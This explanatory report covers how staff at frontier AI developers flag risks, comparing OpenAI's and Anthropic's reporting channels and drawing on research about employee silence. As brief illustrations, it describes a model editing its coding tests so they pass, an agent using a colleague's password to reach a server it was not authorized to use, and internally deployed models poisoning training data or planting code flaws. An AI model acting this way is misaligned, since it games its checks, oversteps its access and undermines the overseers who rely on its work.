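# Who should be allowed to flag risk inside an AI developer

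## What does it mean to flag a risk inside an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees monitor a model's training, test it for faults and often use it in the company's own research before anyone outside can use it. A risk flag is a statement by someone inside the company that a model, plan or practice may cause serious harm. It can be a remark in a launch meeting, a report to a hotline or an estimate of the probability of harm in an anonymous survey.

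Developers differ on who may flag a risk and how. If a company listens only to a few experts, it may never hear from the engineer who saw the problem, but examining every worry from every employee leaves less time for the serious ones.

### Flagging, deciding and whistleblowing

To flag a risk is to pass on information, together with a judgement about it. A person needs no authority to do this and gains none by doing it, because a flag doesn't stop anything by itself. The decision belongs to whoever can halt a training run, delay a launch, pay for another month of tests, or hear the concern and go ahead anyway. Whistleblowing means taking the matter outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, also uses the word for internal hotlines. The narrower sense is more useful, because the legal and personal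 stakes change once information leaves the company.

On paper, OpenAI separates these acts fairly clearly. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets anyone who works for the company raise an AI safety concern. The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information, which is different from checking whether they decided well. An employee can use the channel properly, get a full hearing and still not get the outcome they wanted, and OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Reporting to an outside authority is separate, and staff may do it at any time without telling the company first.

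Managers who mistake every flag for an attempted veto will want fewer people to have the right to raise one, and managers who mistake it for the first step towards a leak will teach their staff to keep quiet. Leaks do often begin as flags. The Transformer reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that nearly all of them had raised the matter informally and then tried an official channel without success before going to the press or to legislators. But a reporter mostly meets people whose internal route failed, so we can't tell from this experience how often such routes succeed.

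### Who is placed to see what

Every developer has a different organization chart, and the charts change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether one such change happened. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Functions change less than team names do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the people who may propose changes to the document include the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

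Training teams assemble the data and run the computers that produce a model, and they are the first to see its behaviour change. An engineer reading logs might notice that a half-trained model has begun to pass its coding tests by editing the tests, when nobody else will look at those logs for a week. Product teams turn the finished model into services and know what customers do with it and how many days remain before a launch. A product manager might learn that a large customer plans to connect the model to a waterworks' pumps, a use that no one has tested.

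Security staff guard the company's systems, especially the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. An analyst on that team might find that an AI agent has used a colleague's password without their knowledge to reach a server it wasn't authorized to use. Safety teams test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards. A biologist on one of these teams might discover that a filter meant to block questions about weapons fails whenever the user writes in an uncommon language.

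Compliance and legal staff compare conduct with the law and the company's own rules. They receive reports from across the company, so they can spot patterns, such as three teams each complaining about the same skipped review and each believing it was a one-off. Executives know the budget, the contracts and the competition. A finance chief may be the only person aware that a large payment depends on shipping the model before the safety tests end. The board of directors meets rarely and reads summaries, but it reads them over years, so a director may notice that the top risk on last quarter's list is missing from this quarter's without explanation.

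Sometimes a risk goes unnoticed because two teams each know only part of it. The safety team may know that a model misbehaves when it has internet access, while the product team knows that next month's release will give it that access.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In the classic design, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, worked this way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic has since loosened the link between capabilities and protections.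 Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Frameworks usually include procedural rules too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that recurring rules include a timetable for tests, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy.

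OpenAI's counterpart has two thresholds, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented paths to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for the first time. *Path to Astra* reports that the model, Astra, could, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rules date from April 2025 and may not last, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising them.

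A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it launches a model, describing its test results and safeguards. A risk report assesses the company's models together rather than launch by launch. Anthropic commits to publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its own staff use, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. This matters for flagging because an engineer who ran a test can compare what she saw with what her employer is about to tell the public. Anthropic notes that staff will be able to object if the public version leaves out too much.

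### Why so much depends on insiders

Much of the danger from a frontier model arises before any harm reaches the public, and where outsiders can't see it. Faulty car brakes, by contrast, cause harm on public roads, and police, insurers and other drivers leave records of it that outsiders can read. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models. A model doing these tasks could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data if it pursued goals its makers did not intend or if an intruder had tampered with it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock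 and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had underscored the growing risks: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which arose from a model evaluation, and early evidence about Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. By late September, OpenAI had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. If risk can arise during a training run, the people watching the run are the ones who can report it in time.

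Outsiders can also find problems when a developer gives them access. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This example supports outside access and suggests that insiders may miss problems in their own systems. But outsiders need the developer's invitation and can cover only what they have time to examine.

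Many of the dangers also involve no breach of the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing whistleblower protections mostly concern violations of the law, whereas a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might violate none. SB 53, which California's governor signed a few months after that report, narrowed the gap by imposing transparency duties and protecting some staff, but did not close it. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's working definition for its legal obligations says includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Much serious harm falls below that threshold. Other harms fit no familiar legal category. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that even a law protecting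 disclosures about public health might not clearly cover the risk of AI persuasion.

An employee who thinks a safeguard is too weak may also be accusing nobody of anything. Police and tax inspectors, by contrast, look for someone who broke a rule, and ordinary compliance hotlines do much the same. OpenAI recognizes the difference by investigating misconduct formally and treating safety concerns as input to a decision. The hard part with a safety concern is establishing whether the employee is right, often without an agreed test.

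### Three routes

A broad employee channel is a reporting route that any member of staff may use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies for one. An employee submits a report, either by name or anonymously. Someone then does triage, a first sort of the reports by seriousness and credibility, and passes on those that merit attention. The argument for this route is that knowledge is spread across the company, and no one can predict whether the next danger will show up in a training log, a sales contract or a security alert. The route also places a heavy load on the person doing triage, who may know less about the subject than the person reporting.

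A specialist panel is a small appointed group of experts that reviews risks and either advises or decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the clearest example. Before a launch covered by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews evidence on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends deployment, further tests or stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, by contrast, experts draft the risk report and gather criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate.

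Anonymous internal forecasting collects employees' probability estimates for defined events without attaching their names. An organizer writes a question precise enough to have an answer, such as whether a given model will take an unauthorized action on a computer outside the company before 1 March. Staff each enter a percentage, and the organizer pools the answers, perhaps by taking the median. A rise from 4 percent in November to 15 percent in January would show a change in what staff know or fear. A prediction market instead uses contracts that pay out if the event happens, and their price can be read as a probability. Both methods are most appealing when measurements cannot settle the question. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more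 subjective than we would like". If the answer rests on judgement, there is a reasonable argument for polling many judges, though a pooled number does not explain what worries them.

### Four tests

A reporting route misses a warning when someone can see a real danger but no decision-maker hears about it. If executives heard the warning, understood it and overruled it, the route worked, though they may have decided badly. Missed warnings are hard to count because most come to light only after an accident, and some never do.

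False alarms are flags that, on examination, point to no serious danger. They use up reviewers' time, can delay a harmless launch and make the next flag easier to dismiss. They can also be hard to count. If an employee reports a weak safeguard and the company repairs it before any harm occurs, the report may look needless a year later.

Capture means bending a channel to serve the interests of managers, a staff faction, shareholders or outsiders. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, a manager can choose who sits on a panel, a faction can agree to enter the same extreme forecast, and a rival can encourage complaints about a competitor's product.

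The last test is whether flags change decisions. A company may run a prompt and courteous hotline for years without ever changing a launch in response to a report. But more influence is not always better, since false alarms can halt good work. Influence is also hard for outsiders to establish, because executives who change course can always say they had already planned to.

Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. If a company invites flags on thin evidence, it will hear about more real dangers but also more imaginary ones, and each report will get less attention unless the company hires more reviewers. A panel can limit false alarms by demanding good evidence, but it then depends on other teams to provide that evidence. Being close to the chief executive gives the panel's advice weight but also exposes the panel to capture. At OpenAI, the leadership that receives the advice appoints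 the members. Anonymity protects a junior forecaster from an angry manager, but it also prevents anyone from asking her what she saw. An executive who learns only that the staff put the danger at 15 percent may not know which safeguard to fix.

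## Why do employees who see a risk often say nothing?

Any reporting route depends on employees using it, and many people who have a concern at work keep it to themselves. Management scholars call the widespread withholding of such concerns organizational silence. A related term, employee voice, means telling someone with more authority about a problem or an idea in the hope of improving things.

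### How silence becomes normal

The idea of organizational silence comes from a 2000 paper by Morrison and Milliken, two scholars at New York University. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of that paper, tries to explain why most of a workforce might keep quiet, which the timidity of a few people can't explain. It begins with managers. People tend to avoid criticism, and when they can't, they often ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack whoever delivered it. Managers find criticism from a subordinate less credible and more threatening to their authority than criticism from a boss. Some also believe that staff mostly look after themselves, or that agreement is a sign of a healthy company, so they see little reason to ask what staff think.

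Managers with these attitudes keep decisions to themselves, run few surveys and consult people who already agree with them. If an employee objects to a plan, they assume he hasn't understood it or dislikes change. Employees compare notes and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless, which Morrison and Milliken call a climate of silence. If an engineer criticizes a project and then misses a promotion, her colleagues may conclude that the criticism was the reason, and the story will spread whether or not it is true. Senior managers hear no objections and may assume that employees agree with them.

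For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about what they hold back at work. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who worked in fields such as finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals, and had spent an average of four years in their current jobs. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to tell their superiors about an issue they considered important, though about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

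Much of what they withheld resembles concerns that arise in safety work. Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about problems in how the organization worked, nine about a policy or decision they disagreed with, and eight about ethics or fairness. One man at a not-for-profit organization said that when there were holes in the research process, staff generally didn't tell the project directors. An employee of an AI developer who thinks a safety test is badly designed has several of these concerns at once, because the test is a colleague's work and management may already have relied on it.

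Employees feared for their reputation more often than they feared dismissal. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging a relationship, and nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label could do harm even if no manager punishes anyone. Coworkers could trust the "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions. She would then struggle to get the information and help her work requires, and her performance and career would suffer. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 indicated that coworkers knew of the issue and also felt uneasy about raising it.

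These numbers come from 40 fairly young business students who chose to take part in a study about speaking to superiors, so they can't be used to estimate how common silence is among AI researchers. People with a frustrating story may have been keener to volunteer. The 85 percent also includes anyone who had held back even once, as most people who have worked for a few years probably have. Milliken and colleagues instead expected any bias to make silence look less common, because MBA students like to think of themselves as outspoken. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of reasons people have for staying silent than of how many people have them.

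### Rules that nobody tests

Some employees keep quiet without weighing the risks of speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studied what people take for granted about when and why speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. The research began with interviews at a large multinational high-tech company, more than 230 of them according to Edmondson in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. Staff there held back ideas for improvements as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether the same beliefs were common, and developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The answers helped to predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other known causes.

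Agility Visual, a consultancy's website, gives sample wordings for the five beliefs. One is that whoever helped create a process will take offence when others suggest changing it. Another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Two others are that employees shouldn't surprise the boss with criticism in front of the group, and that they shouldn't bring up problems in front of the boss's own superiors. The last is that speaking up harms a career.

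People may learn such rules from parents, teachers and sports coaches before their first job. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, explain that a theory is "implicit" when its holder no longer tests it. An employee who never challenges her manager never discovers that this manager would have listened. She may not even feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Such an employee could truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't fear retaliation and still not mention a flawed safety test in a meeting.

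Knoll and colleagues collected data from 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations. Members of the same team or organization tended to hold similar implicit theories, and these shared beliefs helped explain why people kept silent even after allowing for how open the manager was. Open managers also seemed to reduce silence partly through their effect on these beliefs. This suggests that adults can unlearn them at work, but the data didn't show anyone's beliefs changing over time.

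### What a count of reports measures

Edmondson had come to the subject through a surprising result in hospitals. She expected better-led nursing units to have fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 study, reports that investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied. The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly.

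Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes. A comparison within the data supports her. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that the investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few units. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The more open units largely had the higher error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". But the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson could not count undetected errors, so she couldn't rule out that the open units also made more mistakes, or show that they made fewer.

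She later called the underlying condition psychological safety, a climate in which people feel able to ask questions, admit mistakes and raise concerns without being punished or embarrassed.

The hospital result makes any count of risk flags hard to interpret. Suppose one team at an AI developer has 20 safety incidents in a quarter and reports 12 of them, while another has 30 and reports three. An executive who sees only the reports will think the second team is four times as safe. If the executive praises the second team for its record, the first team will learn to report less.

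Developers have something like patients' charts in the automatic logs of what their models and AI agents have done. An auditor could search a sample of the logs for incidents and check what share staff had already reported. A low share would show that staff were staying silent, which can't be seen from the raw count of reports. This wouldn't work for problems that leave no record, such as a researcher's private doubt about whether a test measures the right ability.

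### Fear and futility

Ten of the 40 MBA students said that speaking up would make no difference. A company can't change that belief by protecting people from retaliation, nor can it reassure a frightened employee by promising that managers will act on her concern. The table lists the five outcomes that the interviewees anticipated and shows whether anonymity or visible follow-up would help with each. Follow-up means telling the reporter, and where possible the rest of the staff, what the company did about the concern. The percentages come from Milliken and colleagues, whose interviewees could give several reasons. The judgements about remedies are inferences from those reasons.

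| Anticipated outcome | Share of interviewees | Would anonymity help? | Would visible follow-up help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative label | 30% | Yes, if nobody can guess who reported | Only a little |
| A damaged relationship | 27.5% | Yes, if nobody can guess who reported | Only a little |
| No change | 25% | No | Yes |
| Punishment | 22.5% | Yes, if nobody can guess who reported | Yes, if staff can see that earlier reporters came to no harm |
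| Harm to someone else | 20% | No | Yes, if staff can see that the company treats people fairly |

Researchers disagree about how much of employees' silence fear explains. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a column from a society of workplace psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. Both often come from feeling powerless. NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison and two colleagues found that people who felt they had little power were more likely to keep quiet. A junior employee can reasonably think both that others could hurt her and that nobody important would listen.

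The strongest evidence for treating fear and futility separately comes from *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021). It found that believing one's words will have an effect is more closely related to whether people speak up, while psychological safety is more closely related to whether they withhold what they know. According to Psych Safety's account of the same name, the researchers pooled results from 162 papers and repeated the finding in a six-month study that also checked whether cause and effect might run the other way. *When Is Silence Golden?*, another pooled analysis, found that psychological safety accounted for a large part of the explained variation in silence. A developer that only makes reporting safe may therefore stop some people from hiding what they know without giving them much reason to volunteer it.

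Adding a channel can also change what people report without making them more candid. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of Morrison's later review of the field, describes a study of employees with access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes. Those with more access used them to offer helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb the group's harmony. A developer could receive hundreds of suggestions about its test software but no warning that the launch date leaves no time to run the tests.

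### When everyone already knows

An employee who is neither afraid nor cynical may still say nothing, because she assumes that someone else has spoken up or will. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a workplace survey, then experiments. According to a summary from the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019), the survey covered 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and employees were less willing to raise problems they thought were open secrets. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults had similar results. The effect remained after controlling for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would achieve anything, so neither anonymity nor follow-up is likely to remove it.

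Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially likely where an employee's colleagues get on well with their managers, and they report evidence for this. An employee in such a team can easily assume that a colleague has already told a manager about the problem. A friendly, informal company may therefore be quite vulnerable to this kind of silence, even if it seems to have the least need for a reporting system. A fault that everyone knows about and nobody reports can also come to seem acceptable, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

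Wide access to information makes employees more likely to stay silent unless someone has the job of responding. Anthropic has promised to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, but each reader may leave an obvious omission for the others to report. The company could ask some of them by name to state in writing whether anything important is missing. It could also tell staff that duplicate reports are welcome, since five people who independently notice the same fault give better evidence than one.

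### How firm is the evidence?

Silence is hard to study because usually only the silent person knows about it. Researchers mostly have to ask, and people may misremember or give the answer that flatters them. When one questionnaire covers both beliefs and behaviour, people may also make their answers fit each other. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, compared employees' accounts with their supervisors'. Most of the implicit theories predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but few predicted how much supervisors said those employees spoke up. Supervisors may not notice when employees speak up, or the beliefs may shape how people describe themselves more than how they act.

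The link between psychological safety and silence is better supported, because it appears across many studies and in one that followed people over time. Experiments support the bystander effect, but a student in a laboratory or an adult reading a scenario has much less at stake than an engineer before a launch. Edmondson's hospital study covered few units, but it had the unusual strength that investigators counted errors themselves instead of relying on the survey.

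Morrison reviewed 158 papers from 2014 to 2021. According to Psych Safety's summary, the standard questionnaires don't cover raising misconduct, harassment or fraud, and researchers have tended to assume that speaking up in ways that help people also helps the organization. But a risk flag that delays a profitable model may protect the public and hurt the company, so studies of suggestions for better workflows are only a partial guide to whether employees will raise one. People who pointed out problems also became more anxious, while those who made suggestions felt proud. Morrison found so many conflicting results about leaders' influence that she called it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

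### What changes inside an AI developer

There is little direct evidence from AI workers. In *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, urges developers to publish their internal reporting policies. When AIWI compared six developers, only OpenAI had done so, though Anthropic has since followed. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and found that a large share didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider said that the company automatically told managers when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

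AIWI doesn't give a sample size for the interviews or the survey, or explain how it recruited people. It also campaigns for better protection, and insiders who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to it. The findings show that some AI workers fear their reporting channels or think them useless, but not what proportion do. A developer could find out the proportion among its own staff by surveying all of them anonymously and publishing the questions, the response rate and the results. AIWI wants companies to disclose this kind of evidence.

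The general research does suggest how some features of these companies might affect silence. Many AI employees receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs only if they stay for several years. Someone with a large unvested holding has more to lose from dismissal than her salary, and OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, which became public in 2024, gave even departing staff reason to worry about their equity. Her colleagues hold shares too, so if her flag delays a product that they expect to raise the share price, she may damage the relationships that the MBA students worried about. But a skilled AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, which makes dismissal less frightening than it is for most employees. Silence also depends heavily on what staff believe happened to the last person who objected. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI announced that it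 had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three dispute that account, and whatever the true reason was, their colleagues could conclude that raising concerns is risky.

Small teams weaken anonymity. If only four people had access to a training log, a report that quotes it has four possible authors, and the writing style or technical detail may identify which of them wrote it. Removing the detail protects the reporter but leaves the investigator with little to check. The bystander problem is weaker in small teams, however, because an engineer who knows that only three others saw the log has less reason to assume that one of them will report it. If 500 people can see a fault, the person who reports it is much harder to identify, but each of them has less reason to act. Because hiding a name won't be enough to protect reporters in small teams, developers may also need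 to control who sees a report and how the reporter is treated afterwards.

Loyalty to a mission could lead people to speak up or to stay silent. Someone who joined a company to make AI safer may feel obliged to speak, even if she loses money over it. But if she believes that her employer is more careful than its rivals, she may worry that a damaging report would help a less careful company win. Researchers call silence that protects others prosocial, and a fifth of the MBA students gave protecting colleagues as a reason for staying silent. An anonymous hotline doesn't help this employee, because she isn't trying to protect herself. She needs reason to think that the company can hear bad news and correct itself without the report being used against it.

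Some employees also stay silent because they believe they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution. In many jobs, spending a day gathering evidence first does little harm. With frontier models, proof may require computing time that the employee can't authorize, or access to another team's results. An engineer who sees a half-trained model edit its coding tests may have only two odd transcripts and no idea what caused them. If she waits until she can explain the behaviour, the training run may be over. Managers can make it easier to speak up by asking staff for what they saw and roughly how confident they are, and leaving the search for proof to people with the time and access.

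## What happens to a report made through a channel open to all staff?

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer decides to report that the company released a new model without a test her team had planned. The test would have checked whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but the company moved the launch forward by nine days and didn't run it. Only the engineer, her manager and the launch lead know, and the launch lead entered the test as "deferred" in the launch record. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their reporting rules to show where her report would go.

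### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's channels are open to employees, interns, contractors and others who provide it with services. OpenAI protects people who report without proof, as long as they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The protection doesn't cover anyone who reports something they know to be false or misleading.

Her report is then handled as either misconduct or an AI safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but its examples of AI safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. Skipping the virus test is misconduct if the launch lead knew the framework required it, but a safety concern if he misread the framework or if the test was only the team's own idea. The engineer knows that nobody ran the test, but she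 probably doesn't know what the launch lead believed.

Say she files her report on Monday 2 March and OpenAI treats it as a report of misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, by Wednesday. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to find out whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. They discuss their findings with HR and others who need to know, then agree the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may also notify its board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough. Barring unusual circumstances, the engineer gets an update by 1 April, and the company promises to tell her as much about the outcome as privacy and the law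 allow.

On the safety track, the Compliance team works with subject experts and checks only who made the decision and what they knew. If the launch lead consulted the head of safety and both knew that the virus test hadn't run, Compliance can conclude that this was a business decision with "appropriate stakeholder involvement", even though the model still hasn't been tested. If nobody told the Safety Advisory Group that the test was missing, Compliance can pass the concern to that group, to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This kind of review is much better at catching decisions made without key information than bad decisions by people who were fully informed.

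OpenAI doesn't count this review as a formal investigation. The two-day acknowledgement, the 30-day update and the check for conflicts of interest apply only to reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, the company promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline, even though in this case the public is already using the model. It also doesn't explain how it chooses the subject experts. Few people at any developer understand such tests, and some of them probably work on the team that skipped this one.

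An engineer who reads the rules closely has a reason to call the skipped test an intentional violation, because reports of intentional violations come with deadlines. But that label also turns a question about a test into an accusation against the launch lead, and some employees stay silent to protect their colleagues. OpenAI could remove that reason by giving safety concerns the same deadlines, without having to investigate anybody.

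### Anthropic's channel for breaches of the RSP

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the engineer would first have to work out whether the RSP required the virus test. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests. Releasing such a model with no analysis would be a breach, but leaving one planned test out of an otherwise serious analysis might not be.

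When a company softens its safety framework, staff can report fewer things as breaches. Under the 2023 RSP, an employee could have reported a breach if Anthropic trained a model without the promised protections. Part of that scheme is now only a recommendation to the industry, so failing to follow that part would not be a breach.

Anthropic gave its staff a revised reporting policy in February 2026 and published it in March. The company described the changes in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The revision adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about possible violations. The engineer can therefore ask whether the RSP required the test before she accuses anyone of breaking it.

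Anthropic promises to investigate a formal report promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and record its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company notifies the board promptly and may tell the public. The RSP contains no such promises about informal inquiries, so the board may never learn of the engineer's question if somebody answers it with a confident "no, we didn't have to run it".

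Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) unless the reporter picks another recipient. The RSO also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, so a complaint about a launch may go straight to the person who approved it. But the RSO also understands what a missing virus test means and has the authority to act on it the same day. OpenAI's Compliance team has less of a stake in the launch, but it has to ask someone else whether the missing test matters.

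The first published version, from December 2025, dealt with this conflict less fully. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported that the RSO, then Jared Kaplan, received the reports, and that complaints about his own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic now offers staff several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. When a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is an improvement, but it depends on the engineer knowing who approved the launch and thinking of that approval as "conduct". A board member may also be close to management. Daniela Amodei, who was Anthropic's president and a board member when the first version came out, is the chief executive's sister.

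AIWI noted that Anthropic wrote the December version for employees and board members, although research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use it. In its 2026 survey answers, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it protects former employees, contractors, academic partners and suppliers from retaliation. OpenAI did not list former employees in its answer, though its policy includes them where European Union law requires it. Under that policy, an engineer who resigned over the virus test and reported it a month later might have clearer protection in Dublin than in San Francisco.

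The table compares the three procedures.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of law or company policy, including an intentional breach of AI safety policy | Any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Who handles it first | Compliance or another investigation team | Compliance, with subject experts | The RSO or another recipient the reporter chooses |
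| Timing | Acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days | No date | "Promptly" |
| Who else may hear | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee | The board, every quarter |
| What the reporter learns | The outcome, as far as privacy and law allow | That the review has ended | The RSP makes no promise |

Anthropic's board can expect to hear more about a report than the person who made it does. The Future of Life Institute gave the company's revised policy 0 out of 10 both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving reporters feedback within three months. An engineer who reports a missing test and hears nothing for three months will probably conclude that speaking up changes nothing, even if the company has since run the test.

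### Where anonymity fails

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report anonymously through a dedicated tool. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), and it takes written or spoken reports at any hour. The company tells staff that it can't access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and investigators can send the reporter questions without learning their name. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool.

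Tools like these can conceal which computer a report came from, but its contents can still reveal who wrote it. In the invented case, three people know that the virus test didn't run, and two of them are responsible for skipping it. The launch lead will know who reported it as soon as an investigator asks him about the test, however good the software is.

The engineer may also have made herself identifiable before she opened the tool. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns first through normal business channels, such as discussions about a launch. That is usually sensible, since the people in the room know the background and can often fix the problem in an hour. But if she objects in the launch meeting and an anonymous report makes the same objection a week later, everyone who was there can guess that she wrote it. To be able to report anonymously later, she would have had to stay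 quiet in the meeting, before she knew whether she would need to file a report.

Evidence can also reveal who sent a report. If OpenAI logs who opens its launch records, a screenshot of the word "deferred" might point to one of a handful of people. Copying the record to a home computer and uploading it from there is also risky, because OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its IT system as misconduct unless the law protects the disclosure. The employee could leave the evidence out, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

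A careful investigator can reduce the danger by asking the reporter, through the tool, which details would identify her. The investigator can also request the launch records of every model from the past year and find the missing test among them. This takes longer, but the launch lead can't easily tell what prompted the request. Random audits of launches would help for the same reason, as long as the company ran them often enough that they seemed routine.

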